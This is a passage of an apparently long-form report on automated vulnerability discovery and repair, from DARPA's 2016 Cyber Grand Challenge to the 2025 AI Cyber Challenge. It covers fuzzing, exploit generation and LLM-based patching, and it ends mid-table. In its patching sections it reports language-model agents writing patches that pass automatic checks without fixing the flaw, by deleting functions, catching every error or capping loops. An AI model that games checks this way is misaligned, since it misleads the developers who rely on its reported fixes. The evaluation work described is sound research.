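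### Twenty programs out of 82

*Re: DARPA CGC Recap* (Auto, 2017) quotes statistics about the final that Chris Eagle, who worked on the contest, had posted to a security mailing list. The machines proved flaws in 20 of the 82 programs, and in at least five of those 20 they found a flaw that the challenge author had not intended. Their search was evidently not limited to the kinds of mistake that someone had thought to plant.

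Most of the flaws were stack overflows, like the one in the greeting example, which occur in the part of memory where functions keep their variables and return addresses. Eagle counted only one legitimate success at corrupting the heap, the memory that a program requests while it runs. But heap corruption may have been harder than in ordinary software, because every program managed its heap with custom code that the competitors had not seen before.

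Team Shellphish list how many programs each machine exploited, both in the whole final and in the first 49 rounds, when Mayhem was still attacking:

| Machine | First 49 rounds | Whole final |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Phish | 6 | 15 |
| Mayhem | 10 | 11 |
| Galactica | 3 | 9 |
| Rubeus | 3 | 6 |
| Crspy | 5 | 6 |
| Xandra | 2 | 4 |
| Jima | 1 | 2 |

The last column adds up to 53 but covers only 20 different programs, so the machines were largely exploiting the same ones. The six other finalists together added five programs to Mechanical Phish's 15. This overlap is not very surprising, since the machines all used the same fuzzer.

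Mechanical Phish found crashes that its team considered exploitable in more than 40 programs, but it produced PoVs for only 15. This was partly because a stray line of code made one of its tools reject any challenge consisting of several binaries working together. The team attributed the rest of the shortfall to task-scheduling faults that it had not been able to identify. Another bug made the machine download all the recorded network traffic every minute, so it stopped analysing traffic after 15 rounds. The traffic contained the organisers' tests and rivals' attacks, which were excellent starting points for AFL.

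In their later article, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues add that the approach itself was inadequate. A human attacker will often prepare a program before triggering a bug, for example by creating and deleting a few records so that memory is arranged in a useful way. Mechanical Phish had a "bag of techniques" to apply at the moment of the crash, but it couldn't go back and use other functions of the program first. The techniques therefore failed unless AFL happened to produce a crash with the necessary setup already in place. *Rise of the HaCRS* (Shoshitaishvili, Weissbacher and colleagues, 2017), by several of the same researchers, puts the failure rate for turning crashes into exploits at almost 80%. That is higher than 15 out of 40 would suggest, perhaps because it includes crashes that the team had not considered exploitable.

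The total of 20 might also have been higher if Mayhem had kept working. Nighswander (2017), in *CGC Wrapup Video*, blames Mayhem's breakdown for the many programs without a successful PoV, while joking that he is completely unbiased, and says the first signs of trouble appeared around round 30. The table gives this some support. Mayhem was well ahead after 49 rounds, and Mechanical Phish exploited nine more programs after that, so the second half still had exploitable programs. A working Mayhem would probably have exploited some too, but nobody can know how many of them would have been new. The total is best read as what seven machines managed in about nine hours, with one of them out of action for most of the second half.

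### Mayhem against human teams

The day after the final, Mayhem entered the Capture the Flag contest at DEF CON, a hacking conference in the same city. Teams there attack one another's copies of a set of programs while defending their own. The organisers had copied the format of the Cyber Grand Challenge so that the winning machine could take part. Mike Walker, who ran the challenge for DARPA, said beforehand that any result except last place "would be shocking".

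Mayhem came last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points. The team above it had 73,368, and the winners, a team from Carnegie Mellon that Brumley mentors, had 113,555. Brumley notes that Mayhem was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days. But the scores are a poor measure of how many bugs it found, because the rules of the DARPA final let a team collect most of its points without attacking anyone.

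Brumley recalls that the Carnegie Mellon team once suspected a line of code was vulnerable but could not work out how to exploit it. Mayhem could, because the exploit required tracking a complicated series of branches and the exact state of the program, which Mayhem did in a fraction of a second. A machine searches only for the kinds of attack that somebody has programmed into it, and Brumley credits people with inventing new kinds and with the intuition to know where to look.

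Shellphish was the only team to qualify for both events, so it let Mechanical Phish play alongside its human members. The combined team came tenth. The machine used the inputs that the humans gave each program as starting points for its fuzzer. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that Mechanical Phish found more than half of the team's vulnerabilities by building on human input, and that in many cases it could not have found them otherwise. This was not a controlled comparison, since nobody ran the machine on the same programs without the human inputs, but it led the researchers to try one.

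### Paying strangers to play with the programs

In the HaCRS ("human-assisted cyber reasoning system") experiment, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues extended Mechanical Phish so that it could assign tasks to people. Most of them were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and they needed no knowledge of computing. Each worker saw a short description of a program, some earlier sessions with it and a window for typing input. Workers earned between $1 and $4, plus a small bonus, for getting the program to do something it had not done before. Mechanical Phish added hints, such as words that the program seemed to recognise and messages that nobody had yet made it print. It then gave the workers' input to AFL.

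In total, 183 workers completed 802 tasks for about $1,100. Five computing professionals with no background in security also took part. The researchers tested 85 of the 250 programs written for the Cyber Grand Challenge, and gave each combination of methods eight hours:

| Method | Programs crashed, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| People alone | 1 |
| Fuzzing | 28 |
| Fuzzing and symbolic execution (Driller) | 36 |
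| Fuzzing and people | 48 |
| Fuzzing, symbolic execution and people | 56 |

The single crash in the first row came from the professionals, who created a variable with a blank name in a calculator program. The Mechanical Turk workers crashed no programs by themselves, but adding people to Driller raised the total from 36 to 56. People also helped the fuzzer more than symbolic execution did.

The researchers had chosen the 85 programs because a person could communicate with them in readable text, so people would probably have contributed less on the other programs. The workers also had descriptions written by the programs' authors, which the machine could not use. Before the experiment, one of the researchers had sorted the programs into those whose actions made sense at a high level, like moves in chess, and those whose actions didn't, like steps in a compression algorithm. All 20 of the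 additional crashes were in the first group.

One of these was a game of tic-tac-toe that crashed if a player finished at least one round and then typed "START OVER". In eight hours, neither AFL nor Driller won a round. Workers, who were not looking for a bug, won quickly and then typed "PLAY AGAIN", which was harmless. Although the machine had no concept of winning, it took one of their winning games and replaced the last command with "START OVER", which crashed the program.

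Another program took pizza orders and expected the customer to choose a crust, then cheese, then toppings. Automated methods reached 19% of its code and people reached 52%. In a simple database, the figures were 12.1% and 55.5%, because Driller kept producing new kinds of invalid command while people stored and retrieved records. In several programs that crashed only with human help, people had reached no more code than the machine had, and sometimes less, but they had used the same functions in an order that made sense.

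Shoshitaishvili and colleagues explain that Driller can force a program down the other side of a branch, but cannot steer it toward an outcome such as winning a game, which depends on many branches at once. In 2017, they expected automated techniques to replace the human helpers eventually, but did not yet have a clear idea of what those techniques would look like.

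## Finding bugs with language models in the 2025 final

The Mechanical Turk workers helped Mechanical Phish because they knew what a game or a pizza order was. By 2025, language models could supply some of that knowledge. A model can read source code, recognise that it handles PDF files, and write a script that produces a valid PDF. All seven machines in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge used language models.

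The machines in the 2025 final did not attack one another, unlike those in 2016. According to lkmidas (2025), in each round the organisers' program sent challenges to the team's program. A machine could have up to eight challenges open at once, each with a deadline of six or 12 hours.

The scored challenges came from 24 open-source projects, 14 in C and 10 in Java. The smallest, libexif, reads the data that cameras store in photographs and has about 16,000 lines of code. The largest, the network analyser Wireshark, has 4.9 million. The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand. They took ideas from old bugs but did not copy them, because a language model might have learned about published bugs in training. The organisers used curl, a data-transfer tool, and its lead developer describes the planted flaws as "actual and perhaps even realistic" in *AIxCC curl details* (2025).

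### The organisers chose the question

All the projects worked with OSS-Fuzz, a service that Google has used since 2016 to fuzz open-source software continuously. OSS-Fuzz needs at least one harness for each project. A harness is a small program that feeds test inputs into a chosen entry point of a larger program. For example, one harness for the PDF library PDFBox passes its input to the code that extracts text.

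DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a vulnerability as a flaw that "enables a harness-reachable crash", so a flaw that no harness could reach earned no points, however serious it was. To submit a PoV, a machine had to specify a harness and a detector and supply the input bytes.

People had therefore decided in advance where inputs would enter the program and which failures would count. The machine only had to determine whether any input to the harness would trigger one of the detectors. In C, the detectors mostly caught memory errors. Java programs rarely have those, so people had written detectors for other failures, such as running a command chosen by an attacker.

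Using the wrong detector could hide a flaw. The flaw planted in the video decoder dav1d was a calculation whose result was too large for the number type the program used. The standard memory-error detector does not catch this, and Zhang and colleagues report that Buttercup, the Trail of Bits machine, was the only one to handle it correctly.

Five more challenges had no harness, so a machine would first have had to choose an entry point and write a harness for it. DARPA classed these as research and gave no points for them.

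The organisers also gave the machines 13 bug reports, eight true and five false, to classify as true or false. Three machines relied mainly on finding a PoV that matched the report, and these could confirm a report but never marked one as false. Others used a language model to classify the reports. The best of them, from the team 42-b3yond-6ug, got 10 of the 13 right and Shellphish's got nine, compared with the eight a machine would have got right by answering "true" every time.

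### Full scans and delta scans

Sixteen of the 48 scored challenges were full scans, in which a flaw could be anywhere that a harness could reach. The other 32 were delta scans, in which the machine received a program and a recent change to it, and had to find a flaw that the change had introduced or exposed. The faulty code could be old, since a new setting, for example, might switch on a function that had always been vulnerable. To check that a flaw depended on the change, Team Atlanta's machine, Atlantis, also ran each PoV on the old version and rejected the PoV if that version crashed too.

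Delta scans imitate how developers review new code before accepting it. They also reduce the amount of code a machine has to examine closely. The changes that contained or exposed planted flaws were 163 to 1,407 lines long. One of the Wireshark changes affected 354 of 4.9 million lines.

### What the machines found, and at what cost

Andrew Carney, who managed the contest for DARPA, reported in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that the machines had together found 54 of 70 planted flaws, or 77%. DARPA later corrected the number of planted flaws to 63, which raised the share found to 86%, but did not explain the change.

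The seven missing flaws were probably in the five challenges without harnesses. Carney's slides show 53 challenges in 28 repositories, while Zhang and colleagues count 48 scored challenges in 24. Those five challenges account for both differences, because one of them used OpenSSL, which was already among the 24 repositories. No machine could have scored by finding a flaw in those five, so 63 is the fairer total.

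In the semifinal, in August 2024, the machines found 22 of 59 planted flaws, or 37%. The rise to 86% in the final is not a good measure of how much they improved, because the flaws were different and the semifinal used only five repositories. The final also gave teams more control over their computing. To test patching, its organisers included some flaws that fuzzers could find easily.

The machines also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18, and Zhang and colleagues later listed 25, 10 in C projects and 15 in Java. The list includes buffer overflows in curl and Wireshark, but many of the Java entries are out-of-memory errors. These finds are good evidence that the machines could find bugs unlike the planted ones, though they still had to trigger each bug through a harness.

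DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Carney's slides show that a "task" could be a PoV, a patch, a verdict on a bug report, or a bundle, which links several submissions about the same flaw. At that average, the teams' total spending of $359,000 implies about 2,360 successes. But Zhang and colleagues' figures for each team add up to only 590 submissions, including incorrect ones but excluding duplicates. DARPA's average therefore seems to include repeated proofs of the same flaw. One machine, Lacrosse, sent more than 1,200 PoVs for a single flaw.

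The total comes to about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws. This overestimates what one team would have to pay, because the total covers seven teams finding many of the same flaws and trying to patch them. Theori's machine, RoboDuck, cost about $940 per flaw it proved, and Atlantis cost about $2,400. These figures exclude the cost of building the machines.

### Three ways to use a language model

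Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), published just before the results, raised the question of whether AI should replace traditional tools or supplement them. Every finalist still used fuzzing and ran several fuzzers in parallel.

Six of the seven also had language models create starting inputs for the fuzzers, and all six asked for a Python script that would produce the input rather than for the input itself. This helps when one part of an input depends on another. For example, if a file contains compressed text, changing a compressed byte at random usually makes the file unreadable, but a script can change the text first and then compress it.

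These are the results and spending of the seven machines, from Zhang and colleagues and *ATLANTIS*:

| Machine (team) | Score | Flaws proved | Cloud computing | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | 392.8 | 43 | $73,900 | $29,400 |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | 219.4 | 28 | $18,500 | $21,100 |
| RoboDuck (Theori) | 210.7 | 34 | $20,300 | $11,500 |
| FuzzingBrain (All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain) | 153.7 | 28 | $63,200 | $12,200 |
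| Artiphishell (Shellphish) | 135.9 | 28 | $54,900 | $2,900 |
| BugBuster (42-b3yond-6ug) | 105.0 | 41 | $38,700 | $1,100 |
| Lacrosse (Lacrosse) | 9.6 | 1 | $7,100 | $600 |

The third column may include some of the flaws that nobody had planted.

**Atlantis** combined as many methods as possible, and its builders were willing to include any technique that found something the others missed. When a challenge arrived, Atlantis compiled the program, set aside a share of the remaining budget, and started two separate bug-finding systems.

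Atlantis searched for bugs differently depending on the programming language. Atlantis-C ran three general-purpose fuzzers alongside one that steered toward chosen parts of the code. It collected the inputs that reached new code and shared them among the fuzzers so that each could build on what the others had found. Atlantis-Java began with calls that could be dangerous, such as one that opens a file, and looked for ways an input could reach them.

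The other system, Atlantis-Multilang, worked on both languages and had six ways of generating inputs. One combined symbolic execution with fuzzing, much as Driller did. In another, a language model read the harness and wrote a description of the input format, which a generator used to produce valid inputs. A third used a series of agents, meaning language models that can run tools and choose their next step. These agents mapped which functions called which, picked out suspicious code, and wrote scripts to trigger the suspected bugs.

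Atlantis then reran every PoV, removed apparent duplicates, and submitted the rest. According to the logs, 84 of the 118 PoVs that passed the organisers' automatic checks came from Multilang, 18 from Atlantis-C and 15 from Atlantis-Java. Multilang worked on every challenge and had twice the language-model budget of either of the others, so its higher count doesn't show that its methods were better. The logs are also incomplete, and many of the 118 must still have been duplicates, since Atlantis received credit for only 43 flaws.

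**Buttercup** followed fixed workflows. Its builders divided each challenge into small, well-defined steps and used a language model only for steps that conventional tools handled badly. They avoided the most expensive reasoning models, expecting cheaper ones to be good enough if the steps were simple.

One such step was to write scripts that generated inputs to get the fuzzers started or past a check where they had stalled. Another was to write an input meant to trigger a bug, using the code and general guidance about common types of vulnerability. Buttercup's model judged what looked wrong while writing the input, without first compiling a list of suspected bugs. If the attempt failed, the fuzzers could still use the result, since an input that almost triggers a bug may need only a small change.

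Buttercup's models read 12.8 billion tokens (fragments of words), about three times as many as Atlantis's did, but Buttercup spent less on its models.

**RoboDuck** gave agents more freedom and organised nearly everything around a list of suspected bugs from language models and a static analyser called Infer. Most such suspicions are wrong, so RoboDuck had to filter them. A language model assigns a probability to each word it might produce next. RoboDuck used these probabilities to measure a model's confidence that a suspected bug was real, which cost much less than having the model write out a long argument.

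For each suspicion that survived, one agent looked for an input that reached the suspicious code, and another tried to turn that input into one that caused a crash. Both agents could read the source code, check which lines had run, and pause the program in a debugger. RoboDuck also compared the organisers' bug reports with its list, and sometimes wrote a patch for a suspected bug before it had a PoV.

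All three machines used knowledge of what the code was for, which the 2016 machines could not do. But the list of suspicions, the maps of function calls and the descriptions of input formats were only aids to finding bugs, and nobody checked whether they were complete.

### Comparing the machines with ordinary fuzzing

Zhang and colleagues tried to find out how much the new methods had added. The group includes members of Team Atlanta and two other finalist teams, and people from the company that helped run the contest. This gave them data that outsiders lacked, but also a stake in how the results looked. They had at least two experts review each machine's code, and let the teams check the parts about their own machines.

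In laboratory tests, ordinary fuzzers running in parallel and sharing their inputs found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The seven machines found 22 that the fuzzers had missed, 8 in C programs and 14 in Java programs.

Some of the 22 flaws required inputs with a strict format, such as a spreadsheet or a PDF with an embedded form. Others were behind a condition that gives a fuzzer no sign that it is getting closer. For example, one PDFBox flaw was reachable only through compressed data, and others required text matching a particular pattern. In several curl cases, the program chose which function to call at runtime, so the route to the flaw was not obvious from the code.

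Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models were the main reason for the improvement. Few teams had added other major enhancements to their fuzzers, yet most found flaws that the ordinary fuzzers missed. Their clearest example is FuzzingBrain, which had only ordinary parallel fuzzing and language models and still found several of the 22.

BugBuster complicates this conclusion. It relied on fuzzing and conventional program analysis, and used language models only for supporting jobs such as writing starting inputs. It spent $1,100 on language models, less than 4% of what Atlantis spent, but proved 41 flaws, compared with 43 for Atlantis. A machine could therefore do very well at finding bugs with little use of language models, though they may still have been essential for the hardest flaws.

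### Did it help to know where to look?

Of the 22 flaws that only the machines found, 15 were in delta scans. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the machines were good at targeted detection when a change hinted at a flaw's location. The hint probably helped, since a language model can read 354 changed lines closely but not all of Wireshark. But the 15-of-22 split is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ordinary fuzzers had also left more flaws to find in the delta scans.

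The counts allow a rough check. The fuzzers missed 29 flaws and the machines found 22 of these, so seven escaped both. Zhang and colleagues describe two of the seven in delta scans of curl and two in a full scan of PDFBox, which leaves three whose type is uncertain. The fuzzers must therefore have missed between 17 and 20 flaws in delta scans, and between nine and 12 in full scans:

| If the three uncertain flaws were all in | Delta-scan flaws found, of those the fuzzers missed | Full-scan flaws found, of those the fuzzers missed |
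|---|---|---|
| Full scans | 15 of 17 (88%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Delta scans | 15 of 20 (75%) | 7 of 9 (78%) |

The machines may thus have done much better in delta scans, or no better at all.

Even a clear difference would not have shown that the hint caused it. The delta scans had 30 planted flaws in 27 challenges, usually one each. The full scans had 33 flaws in nine challenges, eight of them in PDFBox. Team Atlanta planned to use about 3,000 processor cores for six hours on a delta scan and 1,500 cores for 12 hours on a full scan. Both scans would get the same amount of computing, but a full scan had three or four flaws to find on average. A delta scan would therefore have been easier in some respects even for a machine that did not use the change.

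A better test would give the machines the same flaws with and without the change that exposed them, which the final did not do. The machines did not always need that hint, however, because in full scans they found seven flaws that the ordinary fuzzers had missed.

### What the machines missed

Nine of the 63 planted flaws were missed by all seven machines. Ordinary fuzzers could find two of those nine under laboratory conditions, but not the other seven.

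Zhang and colleagues attribute failures on such flaws mostly to practical problems. Some projects replaced the standard fuzzing tools with their own, which broke the machines' setup. A flaw in systemd, a program that manages Linux services, caused a crash only on the second run, so some machines that tested an input only once threw away a valid PoV. The organisers ran each PoV 100 times. Other machines treated separate flaws as a single bug, such as five buffer overflows at different lines of one function in the network program shadowsocks.

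Two flaws in curl were difficult for a different reason. An input had to pass through cryptographic transformations to reach them. One of these involved encrypting with AES, a standard encryption method, then converting the result into text. The language models repeatedly got such calculations wrong. An ordinary program can perform AES easily, so Zhang and colleagues suggest having tools check the models' work.

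In PDFBox, one flaw made others harder to find. A single harness led to six planted flaws, four that made the program run for too long and two that made it use too much memory. One was easy to trigger, and once the fuzzers had found it, they kept hitting it and rarely got any further. It also made the program time out, which leaves much less information than a crash, so the machines struggled to tell such flaws apart.

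A person would probably fix the first bug and keep searching. The machines could write patches, but none of them patched a program in order to look for more bugs behind the first one.

### Why reliability decided the ranking

Atlantis scored nearly 80% more than Buttercup, but bug finding accounted for little of the difference. Only 27 points of its 173-point lead came from PoVs, while about 70 came from patches and 71 from bundles. A PoV was worth at most two points, compared with six for a patch and seven for a bundle.

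Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to whether the machines kept working. Atlantis scored in all seven phases of the final, but Buttercup and RoboDuck did well early on and then almost stopped scoring. A likely cause was a Wireshark challenge with 47 harnesses, whose compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk space. RoboDuck also seems to have still been working on challenges from the first phase during the third. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. These explanations are tentative because the teams did not send complete logs to the organisers.

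The conclusion that careful engineering decided the contest would suit members of the winning team. However, Zhang and colleagues also report that Atlantis failed on every challenge from the Java library POI while still signaling that it was running. According to *ATLANTIS*, Team Atlanta had designed for this kind of trouble by giving each challenge its own group of computers, so that a failure on one would not stop work on the others.

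Accuracy also affected the ranking. Machines lost a percentage of their points on each challenge based on the share of their submissions that were wrong. The penalty was negligible at 90% accuracy, 6% at 50%, and 13% at 40%. RoboDuck lost about 16 points, mostly because of bursts of invalid submissions on a few challenges. Without the penalties, it would have finished ahead of Buttercup, which beat it by 8.7 points. Trail of Bits (2025) also believed that accuracy had helped decide second place.

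BugBuster proved almost as many flaws as the winner, but it lost most of its points for patches because of a bug in its own submission code, and it finished sixth.

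## Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

In the 2025 final, a patch was worth more than a PoV because a working fix saves developers more effort than a demonstration of the problem. The machines found 54 flaws and patched 43, with an average time to patch of 45 minutes, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The rules were stricter than in 2016, when generic hardening was enough to protect a program. A patch now had to fix the flaw without breaking anything else. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), which describes the patching system in Atlantis, reports that the organisers checked the submitted patches by hand after the contest.

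### The repair loop

All seven finalists repaired flaws in roughly the same way:

1. The machine gives a language model the error report from a PoV, which usually shows where the program crashed, and lets the model search the source code for the cause.
2. The model writes a change to the code.
3. The machine rebuilds the program with the change.
4. It reruns the PoV to see whether the crash is gone, then runs the project's own tests. BugBuster skipped these tests.
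5. If a check fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. Otherwise the machine compares the patch with earlier ones, to avoid duplicates, and submits it.

Kim and colleagues call a patch that passes these checks "plausible", since it may still be wrong. For example, deleting the crashing function stops the crash, and the tests may never use that function. Team Atlanta mention another false repair, wrapping the entry point of a Java program in code that catches every error.

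A machine can find a crash without information about what the program should have done, but it needs that information to write a good repair. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) gives an example from the programming language PHP. PHP's "range" function, which lists the values between two endpoints, crashed when one endpoint was 9.9 and the other was an empty list. One possible patch makes the function raise an error for such mixed endpoints. But PHP deliberately accepts some mixtures, such as the number 9.9 and the text "0", and converts the text to a number. The PHP developers' own patch preserved this behaviour and the other patch would have broken it, yet both stop the crash and pass the tests that existed at the time.

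### Checking the patches by hand

Zhang and colleagues measured how often plausible patches are wrong. For each of the 63 planted flaws, they gave two agents a PoV and its error report, so the agents did not have to find the flaw. The agents were Claude Code, a general-purpose coding tool from Anthropic, and MultiRetrieval, one of eight patching agents in Atlantis. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025 whose training data ended before the final.

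Each agent had three runs at every flaw and up to three attempts in each run. Two experts then reviewed the patches that had passed every automatic check:

| | Claude Code | MultiRetrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every automatic check | 53 | 57 |
| Accepted by the reviewers | 33 | 31 |
| Rejected by the reviewers | 20 (37.7%) | 26 (45.6%) |

Zhang and colleagues describe these as shares of patches. But 33 and 31 are also the numbers of flaws the agents repaired, so the table seems to count flaws across the three runs combined. If so, one correct patch was enough for a flaw to count as repaired, even if another run produced a wrong patch that passed the checks.

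Running the models cost about $120 for Claude Code and $222 for MultiRetrieval, while the review took a person-week for each agent. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes expert review as usually reliable but too much work given the number of flaws now waiting for repair.

### How a wrong patch passes

Several of the planted flaws made a Java program run for too long, and agents often responded by limiting how many times a loop could repeat. Suppose a file contains a list in which each entry points to the next, and an attacker makes the last entry point back to the first. A program that follows the list will never finish. A limit of 10,000 steps prevents this, so the PoV no longer works. But the program still cycles through the list until it reaches the limit, and it now fails on a legitimate list of 10,001 entries. A better patch would detect when the program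 returns to an entry it has already visited.

Another flaw made the image library libavif read past the end of a block of memory. One patch stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at edges. When libavif converts an image's stored colours into red, green and blue, the result for a pixel can depend on its neighbours, and the patch handled these incorrectly. The project's tests did not detect the error, which a test could have caught only by comparing the output with a correct image.

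Some patches fixed only one route to a flaw. Two flaws, in systemd and the photograph library libexif, involved a dangling pointer, which is an address a program keeps after releasing the memory at that address. The mistake was in a shared function for managing memory, but agents instead changed the code that called it in the run that crashed. Other code that called the function could still hit the same problem. Rerunning the PoV could not reveal this, because the PoV takes only the route the agent had fixed.

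A few patches added new bugs. One patch for systemd removed an instruction that released memory, so the program would gradually use more of it.

The agents did best on textbook mistakes, such as a missing length check, where the error report pointed to the cause and the nearby code was enough to work out a fix. They did worse when the cause was far from the crash, or when the repair required knowledge of the project. Some Wireshark patches, for instance, relied on the length stated in a network packet, which an attacker can falsify, instead of a length that Wireshark had verified.

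### How accurate the finalists' patches were

The machines in the final had to find most flaws before patching them, and could choose which patches to submit. The organisers tested each patch against the PoVs from every team, so a patch that blocked only its own machine's PoV could fail. These are Zhang and colleagues' figures, without duplicates. The numbers of correct patches follow from the accuracy rates:

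| Machine | Patches submitted | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artiphishell | 11 | 11 | 100% |
| Atlantis | 37 | 31 | 83.8% |
| Buttercup | 24 | 19 | 79.2% |
| BugBuster | 4 | 3 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 1 | 33.3% |
| RoboDuck | 63 | 20 | 31.7% |
| FuzzingBrain | 60 | 14 | 23.3% |

The accuracy rates are a poor guide to how well each machine could repair flaws. RoboDuck produced one more correct patch than Buttercup, despite its much lower accuracy. Zhang and colleagues explain that most of the wrong patches from RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain came in bursts on one or two challenges, probably because the machines wrote patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. They also doubt that Artiphishell had solved the problem. Its perfect record covers only 11 patches, and strict filtering and the particular flaws it happened to patch probably contributed.

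About 16% of Atlantis's patches and 21% of Buttercup's were wrong, compared with 38% and 46% for the two agents in the experiment. The gap suggests that Atlantis and Buttercup's extra checks helped, but the comparison is rough because the experiment included flaws that the machines had never found and seems to have counted flaws rather than submissions.

The more accurate machines tended to test a patch on several PoVs, fuzz the patched program, or have a language model criticise the patch. Atlantis used one PoV while writing a patch, then tested the patch on all its relevant PoVs before submitting it. Different inputs can reach the same flaw by different routes, so this can expose a patch that blocks only one route. Artiphishell tested each patch on up to 20 PoVs and then fuzzed the patched program for five minutes. RoboDuck also tested its patches on all its PoVs but did not achieve high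 accuracy.

Atlantis's builders noticed that some of its agents were quick but tended to delete functions or make them return early. Atlantis submitted the first patch that passed its checks, so most of its submissions would have come from these agents. The builders therefore had each worker try the more reliable agents first.

The finalists repaired 16 flaws that neither agent in the experiment could, and the agents repaired nine that no finalist did. Zhang and colleagues attribute the finalists' failures on those nine mostly to practical problems. For one Wireshark flaw, Atlantis had an agent that could write the patch, but building Wireshark took up most of the 30 minutes allowed. Seven Java flaws were not repaired by any finalist or agent. Four of these were infinite loops, and their timeouts gave the agents little information to start from.

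### Patching a flaw without triggering it

In the semifinal, a machine could not earn points for a patch unless it had its own PoV. The organisers dropped this rule for the final because it penalised machines that were better at repairing flaws than at finding them. RoboDuck, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse then wrote some patches for suspected flaws that they had not managed to trigger. This can work when a mistake is obvious in the code but hard to reach with an input. According to DARPA's presentation, the machines patched 11 unplanted flaws in Java projects, three of them without a PoV.

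Without a PoV, a machine has no crash to rerun and no proof that the flaw is real. The three machines therefore limited the number of such patches and delayed submitting them. RoboDuck waited at least 45 minutes and considered how well its earlier patches had done, while Lacrosse waited until half an hour before the deadline. These three machines also had the lowest accuracy in the final, but that doesn't show that patches without a PoV caused it, because bursts of invalid submissions on a few challenges may also have lowered their accuracy.

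The clearest example of machines fixing bugs they had not triggered is the five buffer overflows in shadowsocks. Three machines patched some of these overflows without having a PoV for them. Two of the three wrote patches only in response to a PoV, so their patches for one overflow must have covered others too. Zhang and colleagues conclude that some machines recognised the repeated mistake and fixed every instance together.

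This is evidence that targeted analysis can produce some general understanding. In 2016, Mechanical Phish could exploit an overflow without identifying the programmer's mistake or finding the same mistake elsewhere. But all five overflows were in one function, which the language models had reason to read anyway. The case does not show that a machine would have searched the rest of shadowsocks for the same mistake, or that it could have explained what the rest of the program did.

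### Whether newer models write fewer wrong patches

Older models often failed in the same way as the agents in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) reports a manual check of 31 patches that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote for the Linux kernel. Fourteen prevented the crash but had little or nothing in common with the real fix.

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeats the experiment on the same 63 flaws and provides the most direct evidence of progress. The team tested ten combinations of coding agent and model, in their February 2026 versions, and reviewed all 630 results by hand. The best combinations repaired about 45 flaws, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier experiment. About 20% of their plausible patches were wrong. The weakest combination repaired about 36 flaws, and about 40% of its plausible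 patches were wrong. The repair counts may understate the improvement, because each combination ran only once, while the earlier experiment combined three runs.

The reviewers found 145 wrong patches that had passed every automatic check. The most common problem, in 55 cases, was that the patch changed or broke the program's intended behavior. In 38 cases, the patch removed the symptom and left the cause. Other patches used the wrong remedy. In a challenge based on the Java logging library Log4j, many agents restricted a dangerous lookup feature to certain protocols, when the correct fix was to disable it. The reviewers could not agree on four patches, so even experts do not always have a definite answer to check a patch against.

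Team Atlanta also had a language model choose among plausible patches from different agents, without telling it which were correct. The chosen patches were usually at least as good overall as those of the best single agent. Using more than three candidates did not reliably help. The team suggest that a wrong patch is easier to recognise next to a correct one, for example because the comparison exposes redundant checks or unrelated changes.

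Le and colleagues studied 112 real bugs from 84 open-source projects. To judge the patches, they used tests that the projects' developers had added when they fixed the bugs, which the agents never saw. In the PHP example, such a test checks that the function still accepts 9.9 and "0". These are the results for three Claude models, from oldest to newest:

| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the developers' tests | Crash-stopping patches that failed those tests |
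|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

The newest of these models was clearly better, but about a third of its crash-stopping patches still failed. Some of those may have been reasonable repairs that differed from what the developers wanted. But the models may also have seen some of the official fixes in training, which would make the results look too good. Stronger models have appeared since both studies, so the current failure rate may be lower.

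Le and colleagues also tested how much a PoV helped Sonnet 4.0. For 62 bugs in Go programs, the PoV was a short, readable program that showed which function failed and how to call it. With it, the share of patches that stopped the crash rose from 69% to 95%, but the share that passed the developers' tests rose only from 42% to 48%. The PoV gave the model much better information about the crash it had to stop, but little about what the program should do on other inputs.

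## What the bugs found say about the bugs that remain

A PoV proves that one bug exists, and a good patch removes it, but neither shows how many other bugs the program has. If a machine finds 20 bugs in a program, it may have found nearly all of them, or the program may be so badly written that hundreds remain. A search that finds nothing is just as hard to interpret. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count animals, and some of their methods also work for bugs.

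### Sampling behaviours like species

An ecologist trapping insects in a rainforest never catches every species, but the rare ones in the traps give a clue to how many are missing. Many are probably missing if half the species caught turned up only once, and few if nearly all turned up dozens of times. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this reasoning to fuzzing by treating each input as an animal and the program's behavior on that input, such as the path it takes and whether it crashes, as the animal's species.

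The main tool is the Good-Turing estimate. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, it came from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on breaking German naval codes in the Second World War:

chance that the next input shows something new ≈ behaviours seen exactly once ÷ inputs run

If a fuzzer has run 1,000 inputs and seen 30 behaviours, five of them only once, the estimated chance that the next input will show a new behaviour is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. This works because any of the 1,000 inputs could have come last. The last input would have shown something new only if no other input had behaved the same way, which is true of five of the 1,000.

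Böhme ran AFL, the fuzzer that every 2016 finalist used, on the image library libjpeg-turbo for a week. These are the figures from the first day:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs run | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
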